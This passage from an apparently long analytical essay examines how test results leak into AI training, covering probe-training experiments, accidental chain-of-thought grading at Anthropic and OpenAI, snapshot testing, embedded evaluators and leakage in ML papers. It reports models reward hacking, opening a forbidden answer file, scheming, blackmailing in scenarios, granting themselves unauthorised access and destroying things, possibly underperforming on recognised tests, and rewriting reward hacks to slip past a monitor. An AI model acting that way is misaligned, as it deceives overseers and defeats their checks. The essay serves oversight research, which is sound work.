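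| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22 or 23% of the prompts. Preference training reduced this rate. Imitation raised it to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it, so the penalty hardly slowed the rise. The test used only 100 prompts, which makes that difference three replies, and each version was trained only once.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that training on probe preferences preserved the probes better than training on the text classifier. They suggest that the model has to keep the distinction the probes detect to learn the preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes labelled the original model's replies before training began, so training put no direct pressure on the activations. The low figures in the first row are harder to explain. A new probe should do at least as well as one fitted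 on the old model, but here it did worse (0.770 compared with 0.866). The new probes may have had too few examples to learn from, since so few toxic replies were left after training.

If the drop in the first row is real, it is a problem for the strict position. Nobody had trained on a probe in that case, yet the held-out probes still lost accuracy, so keeping a test out of training wouldn't be enough to keep it accurate.

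Preference training feeds the probes' readings back to the model through the data, because the probes' scores determine which replies the model is trained to prefer. Penalty training feeds them back through the gradient, which passes through the probe into the model. The penalised probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 when the model was not trained on it, and the held-out probes lost only about a point. But all the probes were trained on labels from one classifier, which was also used to count the toxic replies, so none of the figures in the table can reveal whether that classifier misses veiled insults.

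The researchers conclude that ensembles of probes are largely unnecessary if developers can fit new probes afterwards. They also cite the low average cosine similarity between their probes' weights (0.25) as a sign of diversity. But low similarity doesn't show that the probes make different mistakes, because activations have so many dimensions that two probes can have very different weights and still classify inputs almost identically.

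### Does a new probe restore the lost test?

Later experiments trained harder against probes and measured this directly. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and a forbidden file contained the exact number. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers lowered the reward according to a probe's score, the model stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. On chess puzzles not used in training, it opened a similar file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model. A log of opened files doesn't depend on any probe, so these are sound measures of success.

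The researchers compared versions in which gradients could pass through the probe into the model with versions in which only the reward changed. They did the same for harmful text, using two other models. The first two rows below give balanced accuracy, and the others give AUC. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| What the probe detects | Gradients through the probe | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New probe, after |
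|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | Yes | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file | No | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful text | Yes | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful text | No | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |

With gradients, the original probe became nearly useless even though the model had stopped opening the file. Without them, the probe lost some accuracy on the puzzles and little on harmful text. A new linear probe worked almost as well as the original had. The harmful-text results come from single runs, but the pattern is the same for both properties.

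Holding back existing probes gave less protection. For harmful text, the penalty applied at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onwards. Fitting new probes after training restored the test in this case. A linear probe may not always be enough. In an experiment with an image model, a new linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.59 after concept erasure, while a nonlinear one still exceeded 0.98.

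Nanda guessed that a probe refitted throughout training would do more damage than a fixed one, because it might teach the model to represent things in ways no probe can read. Libon and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Fixed probes failed as a training signal, because their penalty fell to zero while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. Training against continuously updated probes greatly reduced harmful answers, and new linear probes still had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. This is evidence against Nanda's guess, at least for models and training runs of this size.

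In the same study, training against dishonesty probes raised Qwen3-14B's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly. The honesty scores are probably somewhat too high, because the checkpoints were chosen for their scores on the same 100 prompts. Even with the probes, the harmlessness training produced models that rarely refused harmful requests outright and gave many garbled replies.

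These results show that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text after training. They only partly show whether a probe would respond when the trained model itself misbehaves, which is what an auditor needs to know, because both groups tested their new probes on text from existing collections or from the original model. That choice was sensible, since the trained models produced few bad examples of their own.

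The probes' accuracy also limits their usefulness. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for both kinds of text, the best balanced cut-off misclassifies about 21% of each kind at an AUC of 0.87 and about 7% at an AUC of 0.98. The harmfulness probes were therefore modest tests even before anyone trained against them, which supports Nanda's doubt about how much there is to protect.

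A new probe also needs labelled examples. These are easy to get for toxic comments or opened files, because the output or a log shows what happened. They are much harder to get for models that hide their aims, and detecting such models is the main reason to keep some readings of a model's internals out of training. Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden aim and practise on it, but they then have to assume that the probe also works on a model whose aims arose by accident.

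Monitoring is harder to recover with chains of thought, because if training removes the relevant reasoning from the text, even a better monitor won't find it there. Developers would then have to turn to activations, where probes may still work if they fail independently of chain-of-thought monitoring.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how correlated the detectors are. Two detectors may miss the same misbehaviour from the start, or training against one may make the other less accurate. If most detectors fail together under training pressure, Schoen is right that training on internals uses up the last test. If they fail separately, developers can train on some and audit with the rest. In the experiments so far, probes fitted before training often failed together, while probes fitted afterwards usually worked. But those experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, and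 studied behaviour that people can recognise without a probe.

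## How does the separation break down when companies train and test large models?

The probe experiments were small enough for one team to know exactly what its training code did. A large company trains a model on many kinds of tasks at once, and an evaluator can become part of training by accident. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders in their training runs had been able to read chains of thought that were supposed to stay out of training.

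### Graders that could see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns a reward to each attempt at a task, called an *episode*. The grader may be a simple program or another language model. If it can see the reasoning as well as the answer, the reward may depend on how the reasoning looks. The proposed ban is meant to prevent this pressure on the reasoning.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026), Anthropic states that it doesn't train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to the reasoning screened some transcripts of earlier models before Mythos Preview was trained on them. Second, a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its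 graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no separate figures for them.

Anthropic doesn't know what effect the error had on Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have changed how well the model can reason without showing it, or keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without being detected, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. This comparison can't isolate the error's effect, because Mythos Preview is far more capable than the earlier models and at least two of them had the same error. In a separate test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and it solved them just as well, so it wasn't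 hiding useful information in its choice of words there.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier lapses. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With the older Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to train against the reasoning.

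Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody had the job of checking all of them for this mistake. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed it. The chance of that sample including no affected episode is only about 0.02%. The smaller error affected 0.01% of episodes, so a 95% chance of finding one would require about 30,000 samples. To catch the smaller error, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

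In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI researchers Korbak and Carroll had cited the company's "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly" to chains of thought when they announced a new measurement that OpenAI would publish from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

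### What OpenAI's tests could and couldn't rule out

OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it over past training runs. The system is also the main safeguard against a repeat. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

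OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions. It also tracked how well a monitor could spot misbehaviour from the chain of thought, using tests like those in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

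Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, if two blind graders disagreed in 3% of cases, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts.

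Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Those episodes would make up 15 in every million overall (the review's figure is ten times that, apparently by mistake), but over a long run the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire. The monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning would be unchanged. A monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, but researchers would have lost an early sign that it had bad aims. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

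The small percentages are less reassuring than they seem because the training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that a run contains ten trillion tokens. If the grader saw the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes, and this affected 1% of its verdicts in those episodes, then 1.5 billion tokens were still trained with pressure on the reasoning. That may be more than in almost all published experiments on how quickly such training makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions might disappear faster.

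OpenAI added important details after Redwood Research commented on a draft, but readers still have to take some of its assurances on trust because it hasn't shared the evidence for them. The reviewer thinks a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting would find the disclosure unconvincing.

Fixing the graders doesn't undo everything, because new models are trained partly on transcripts from older ones. Anthropic traces this influence to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewards for outputs can also change how a model reasons. Redwood Research thinks both effects may well matter more than OpenAI's accident, and warns against focusing too much on the accidents.

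### Testing snapshots until they pass

Most feedback at these companies is slower and deliberate. Staff test a model, find a problem and change the training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticised this routine in 2025, after Anthropic published the *system card* for Claude 4, which describes the model and its tests. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same alignment tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to steer the training, and released a snapshot once it passed enough tests. A procedure like that always ends with a model that passes, so passing is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

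A deceptive model that knows when it is being tested would pass the tests, as would one that has learned to behave well only in the tested cases. A model could also pass by luck. If a bad training recipe gives each snapshot an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten snapshots passes. The real figure would be lower because snapshots from one run resemble each other. nostalgebraist suspected that the system card would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive and the company had wrongly believed its checks were sufficient.

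Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of an Anthropic model and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo did not examine the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic expected that version to do better, but nostalgebraist pointed out that the company based this expectation on the same procedure that was in doubt.

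Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied, conceding that they hadn't reserved any test for the end. They said they had kept track of which tests had influenced training and given more weight to those that hadn't. Most of the assessment involved searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, which is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions, although one of them granted that a developer could also iterate until the search found nothing. They hadn't made a targeted fix for the model's tendency to blackmail people in certain scenarios, because they didn't understand its cause and thought that training on similar scenarios would only hide it. They also said that the system card was never meant to prove the model safe.

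Their best argument was that a model that became deceptive during training would probably have slipped up before it was good at hiding, and that testing snapshots could catch a slip that a single test at the end would miss. This is a good reason to test early and often, but it supports looking at the results more than training on them.

nostalgebraist wanted some tests to run only on the final model, as a condition of release, and saw the difficulty with this. If the model fails, the developer will try to repair it, and the test has then guided the training after all. But a test that does this once or twice gives away far less than one that runs on every snapshot, as the theory of adaptive reuse would predict.

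By April 2026 Anthropic had a more formal arrangement, which it compares to the division into training, validation and test data. Audits and monitoring serve as the test set. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small fixed evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. In one case, a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between datasets that made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style, and they corrected the imbalance without adding any safety research requests. If refusals of such requests then fall, the model can't simply have memorised the right response to them.

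Anthropic also changed the training of Mythos Preview after the model, when staff tried it internally, gave itself access it shouldn't have had and destroyed things to get round obstacles. Anthropic added training tasks that penalise this behaviour, made them unlike its evaluations, and did not tune them against any evaluation. The tasks give no reward for finishing the job, so they don't reward the model for doing the same thing more discreetly.

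This design is sensible, but it doesn't fully separate testing from training. A different audit result would have led to different training, and the developer will presumably reuse some of the audit methods on the next model. A stricter developer could reserve whole categories of misbehaviour for testing, have people outside the training teams write the scenarios, and run them once before release.

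Anthropic also measured how much feedback a model needs to get past a monitor. It selected transcripts of *reward hacks*, in which a model earns reward without properly doing the task, that a key component of its training monitor reliably caught. Mythos Preview then rewrote them to be harder to detect. With one attempt at each, detection rates fell by between 1 and 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts, and with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered one. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train models against this monitor. That is fair as long as the monitor stays separate from training, and the accidents with chains of thought are a reason to keep checking that it does.

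### When the model recognises the test

A developer can keep a test out of training and still learn little from it, because the model may be able to tell that it is a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test. Its suspicion would also matter less if it were just as common during ordinary work, since the model then couldn't use it to behave well only in tests. But the loss of evidence could be large. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 cases of a test. If that behaviour is typical, developers can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. If it suspected a test in 960 of the cases and developers count only the other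 40, the limit rises to about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

Some clues that a model is being tested are easy to remove, such as a working directory called "testbed" or a statement in the prompt that the model will be scored. Others come from training. Redwood Research warns that developers who train on *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave, may teach a model what staged situations look like, especially if the same process generates the training examples and the tests. As the results of repeated testing slowly feed back into training, later tests could therefore become easier for the model to recognise.

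Tests of a model's abilities have a related weakness, because a model that recognises them could do badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview can probably tell that its secret-keeping tests are tests, so the company can't rule out deliberate failure. The usual remedy is to train the model on the task until it shows its full ability. Here that could mean training it against a monitor that reads its reasoning, which would teach it the skill that the test is meant to measure. OpenAI's researchers similarly warn that evaluations could overestimate how safe models are if the models learn to reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored.

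It is harder for a model to mistake real work for a test. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview occurred when staff used the model for complicated jobs, and Anthropic's evaluation suite had not produced anything as serious. But a developer who relies on real use learns about a problem only after the model has had a chance to do damage.

### Evaluators inside the company

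Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company before then, and is too narrow, because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. It also lists models' ability to recognise tests as a limitation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies.

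| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it develops them |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far and, in a planned second assessment, the company's monitors |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
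| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

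METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material.

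METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These terms were clearly better than those for the June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) states at the top of its post on that evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

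OpenAI's newer terms are less restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, lists publication and "responsible disclosure periods" among the matters its protocols cover. According to Apollo Research's summary of its agreement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

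Access is the weaker point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Within weeks, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training," according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said talks were continuing. Researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Meinke could at least object in public, which an evaluator who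 needed the company's approval could not have done.

With enough access, outside evaluators can check the separation. They can sample what the graders see, and Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying how Opus 4's reasoning was exposed. They can also compare training data with test scenarios. Apollo Research's agreement provides for records of *training interventions*, the changes developers make to a model's training. From these records, evaluators should be able to tell whether an earlier test result led to a repair and how closely the repair resembled the test.

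Outside evaluators can't stop a developer from using their findings, and in most cases nobody would want them to. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The work may be valuable, but it makes Goodfire's tools part of how OpenAI develops the model. A good result from those tools is then weaker evidence. The same would happen to Apollo Research's scenarios if OpenAI trained on them.

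An evaluator can protect part of its evidence by keeping some scenarios private and telling the company only whether the model passed. This makes repairs harder, because engineers can't study a failure they haven't seen. A compromise is to hand over some failures in full and keep different scenarios private for checking the repaired model. Someone then has to run that second check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months, so both could end before OpenAI has trained a new model on the findings.

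## How do papers report the separation, and how can a reader check it?

METR and Apollo Research can ask a company for its training records, but most readers have only the published paper, sometimes with code and data. They have to judge from a sentence or two in the paper whether the researchers kept the evaluation out of development.

Such sentences deserve some suspicion, because careful researchers often get the separation wrong without noticing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of how scientists in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security, had used machine learning. The reviewers found errors in 329 papers, and every review included cases of leakage. In the 11 reviews that give the number of papers examined, 297 of 487 papers (61%) had errors. That share isn't representative of science as a whole,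 because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that documented failures. But they consider 329 a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types. The table applies each of them to a pneumonia classifier.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen with X-rays |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team measures accuracy on the training images |
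| Joint preprocessing | The team duplicates the rarer kind of image before dividing the data, so copies end up in both sets |
| Joint feature selection | The team picks the image features that best separate sick from healthy patients, using all the images |
| Duplicates | The original collection contains the same X-ray twice, once in each set |
| Illegitimate features | The model also receives the patient's prescriptions, which include antibiotics for pneumonia |
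| Temporal leakage | The team claims to predict future cases but trains on later X-rays than the ones in the test set |
| Dependent samples | Different X-rays of one patient are in both sets |
| Sampling bias | The team leaves out borderline cases, or tests at one hospital and claims the result for all |

Sampling bias means that the test images don't represent the patients the paper makes claims about. It can occur even if the model received no information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

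The taxonomy mostly concerns data, whereas the feedback routes described at the start concern test results. None of the eight types specifically covers choosing a checkpoint by its test score or redesigning after a disappointing result. Both would fall under the taxonomy's broader heading of a lack of clean separation between training and test data, but an author who checked only the eight types could overlook them.

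Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these claims depended on leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had misused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth had included variables that were close proxies for civil war. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better.

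Kapoor and Narayanan propose that every paper basing a scientific claim on a machine-learning model include a model info sheet, a form in which authors give a precise argument, for each type of leakage, that their model is free of it. The sheet builds on model cards, short documents that describe a model and its performance. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these sheets would have exposed the leakage in every civil war paper. In 2024, they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for such papers, some of them about leakage. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards for evaluations of AI systems. These cards record who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

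### What five recent papers rule out

Five papers from 2026 describe the separation in very different terms. Li and colleagues give the most complete description, for PostDiag, their method for diagnosing and revising formulas. Each task in their benchmark has 5,000 observations. One test set contains the 500 with the latest times or highest temperatures, beyond the range of the training data, and another contains 500 drawn at random from the rest. The search uses the remaining 4,000, with 3,000 for fitting coefficients and 1,000 for diagnosis. Li and colleagues state that they never use either test set to generate candidates, diagnose them, revise them, accept a revision or select a formula. A reader with the code can check each of these steps. They also state that the diagnosis changes the formulas.

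The list covers what the program does, but not the decisions people made beforehand. PostDiag decides how to revise a formula by comparing its diagnosis with two thresholds, which Li and colleagues set after trials on "a small held-out subset of tasks". Those tasks guided a choice, so "held-out" means the opposite here of what it means for the test sets. If they are among the 129 tasks in the reported results, the results are too good, though probably only slightly, because the same two thresholds apply to every task and to seven different search programs. With one of those programs, PostDiag raised the share of formulas accurate to within 1% from 21.2% to 28.9% on the test set beyond the training range.

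In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with two rewards, PickScore and a vision-language model's assessment of whether the picture matched its prompt. They calculated every metric "post hoc" from saved checkpoints and report no reward values recorded during training. This removes a bias, because their training method deliberately perturbs the pictures it generates, so rewards recorded during training belong to different pictures from the ones a user would get.

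For each checkpoint, they also draw a fresh set of 4,096 prompts and new random noise, but the prompts come from the same 25,432 used for training. At 432 prompts per epoch, the generator has trained on each one about 3.4 times on average by epoch 200, so the scores measure how far training raised the reward on prompts it had already seen. The scores are enough to compare two training methods that used the same prompts, but they are weak evidence of how the generator handles new ones.

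Other metrics with their own prompts fill this gap. On one measure of how well pictures match prompts, the new method scored 82.13 after 200 epochs, compared with 71.06 for an older method called Flow-GRPO. McAllister and colleagues also report the best score at any epoch, which was 84.25 for the new method and 79.56 for the old. Giving both figures is useful because choosing the best epoch can't explain a large gap at a fixed one, though it could easily explain smaller gaps between best scores, such as the 0.34 points separating four versions of their method. They also used this measure to compare nine combinations of settings and adopted the one that did best overall, so it influenced their decisions even though it was calculated after training.

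A stronger claim comes from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes*. From maps of the connections between brain regions, their system distinguishes healthy people from people with two early forms of cognitive decline. It works in four stages:

1. The researchers train classifiers to recognise the three groups.
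2. They train a generator to alter a person's connections until these classifiers assign the person to a different group.
3. The differences between the original and altered connections give an attention map, which shows the connections that matter for the diagnosis.
4. They multiply each person's connections by the attention map and train a separate, final classifier on the result.

They test the final classifier by cross-validation over five groups of people (folds). They call the early classifiers and the final diagnosis "functionally separated" because the final classifier never receives the early classifiers' predictions.

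The conclusion doesn't follow if the early classifiers were trained on people who are later in a test fold. Those people's scans and diagnoses would have influenced the early classifiers, and through them the generator, the attention map it produced and the final classifier's inputs. This would be an indirect form of joint feature selection. Shen and colleagues list the group averages, attention maps and final classifiers as derived only from the training folds, but they don't list the early classifiers.

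Both stages used people from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The final test involved 198 of them and the early classifier for functional connections trained on 184, so the overlap can't be complete, but it could be large. Its effect on accuracy is hard to guess. An attention map that summarises whole groups is unlikely to encode one person's diagnosis. But 160 brain regions have 12,720 possible connections, and among 198 people many of those will differ between groups by chance. Retraining the early classifiers for each fold, without that fold's test subjects, would show whether the overlap affected accuracy. Shen and colleagues deserve some credit for writing out their argument, because a reader couldn't find the gap otherwise.

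Jayaraman claims much less for the prescription reader, which had no held-out test. The old system dates from 29 October 2026 and the new one from 3 November. A public archive holds an earlier version of the paper that covers only the old system, so readers can see which results came before the redesign. Jayaraman also discloses that the cut-off for rejecting poor photographs came from earlier photographs of the same prescriptions, and withdraws a claim that better text recognition had lowered the number of drugs found. The apparent drop came from comparing separate sets of photographs and disappeared when both systems processed the same ones. These disclosures show where feedback happened rather than ruling it out.

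In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fixed their protocol before comparing two ways of adapting a language model to recognise unsafe prompts: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead. They decided in advance how small a difference would count as no difference, so a reader can rule out a margin chosen to suit the result. They used the validation data only to choose learning rates, not to stop training early or pick a checkpoint.

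A choice fixed in advance can still be a poor one. At the learning rates Alderete and colleagues had specified beforehand, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three percentage points. When they chose both rates by the same search, for one of their two model designs, the methods were equivalent. They also cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that earlier reports of equal performance had used the same data to choose checkpoints and to report results. With separate data, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

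Alderete and colleagues also checked the public dataset. They found that 219 of its 1,964 test prompts were also in the training data, and they removed these before scoring. In 34 of the 219 cases the two copies had different labels, so a model that had memorised the training labels would have been right on the other 185, or 84%. If it was right on 80% of new prompts, keeping the duplicates would have raised its overall accuracy by only about half a point, but that still matters when the methods differ by two or three points.

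### A statement that names the routes

Many papers use a phrase such as "used only for evaluation", which is too vague to rule out much. Choosing the best checkpoint is a kind of evaluation, and so is a test that leads a team to redesign its model. The phrase would also be true of a measure the team picked from five because it gave the best result. Shahi and Bagale used nearly the same words about their chest outline, and readers can trust the claim only because the paper also describes how the training worked.

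A better statement goes through the feedback routes one by one, and records who saw the results, when they saw them and how many variants the team tried. An invented team with a pneumonia classifier might write:

> We trained 21 networks between 2 March and 17 April and chose one network and checkpoint by AUC on the validation set. The lung share was not part of the loss, and we did not use it to filter training images, choose a network or checkpoint, or withhold predictions. The released program does not compute it. We first measured the lung share of these networks on 20 April, after publishing a fingerprint of the final weights, and have not changed the model since. The two of us who saw the results had both worked on the training. We tried three ways of computing the lung share, only one of them planned, and report all three. In January, an earlier classifier had a low lung share, so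 we cropped the edges of all images. The current test set contains none of the patients from the January test. A separate program draws the lung outlines. The classifier does not use this program, but both learned from images from the same hospital and may share some errors.

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weight file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code, so anyone can later confirm that the team tested the model it had finished by 20 April.

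Authors are most likely to leave out the January episode. Because the team cropped the images in response to a low lung share, a higher share now partly shows that cropping worked, even on new patients. A team that trains on one judge and tests with another can use the same kind of statement, provided it names both judges and the models they came from.

### Checks on the code and data

A reader or reviewer with the code can test parts of such a statement. One check is to remove the evaluation and see whether anything changes:

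1. Run the training twice with the same random seeds and confirm that the final weights are identical. Some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, so this may require a special setting.
2. Delete the code that computes the lung share and run the training again.
3. Compare the weights with those from the first two runs.

Identical weights show that the lung share didn't enter this training run. Different weights are a reason to look closer, but they don't prove feedback. If the evaluation code picks sample images at random, it may use the same random generator as the training code and so change every later draw in training. Giving the evaluation its own generator prevents this false alarm.

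A more thorough version keeps the evaluation code but makes it return false scores. The reviewer then compares the weights, the checkpoint saved as the best, and the released predictions. This directly tests whether different scores would have led to a different model. Redwood Research's proposed test for graders that can see a model's reasoning follows the same logic. Repeating the full training of a very large model isn't feasible, but a reviewer can repeat a few hundred steps from a saved checkpoint. This can reveal only feedback that acts during those steps.

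Tracing files covers more of the development process. Operating systems can log every file a program opens, so a reviewer can check whether anything the evaluator writes is later used in training, filtering or selection. Listing the files the evaluator reads is just as useful. If they include the program that also cropped the training images, the evaluator and the training pipeline share a component. The same approach works for people in a dataset. Shen and colleagues could compare the identifiers of the ADNI subjects behind their early classifiers with those in each test fold. This would take minutes and reveal any overlap.

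Another check is to repeat the whole pipeline with the labels shuffled, so that the diagnoses are unrelated to the X-rays. A sound pipeline should then do no better than guessing. With 900 test images, half of them labelled as pneumonia, its accuracy should be within about 3.3 percentage points of 50% in 95% of runs. A pipeline that selects features using the test labels may score far above that. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by test accuracy adds at most about 2.6 points on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a single shuffled run but can be detected by averaging 20 runs.

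Whether the check finds patient overlap also depends on how the reviewer shuffles the labels. If all of a patient's images get the same random label, a network that recognises patients from the training set will score above 50% on those patients, which exposes the overlap. If each image gets its own random label, recognising the patient doesn't raise the score, so the check misses the overlap. Neither method can detect illegitimate features, such as an antibiotic prescription, because shuffling also breaks their link to the diagnosis.

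Shuffling can also test whether the lung share reflects what a network has learned. A network trained on shuffled labels has learned nothing about pneumonia. If most of its heat is still inside the lungs, a high lung share is little evidence of what the real network has learned. Shen and colleagues mention checks of this kind for their attention maps as future work.

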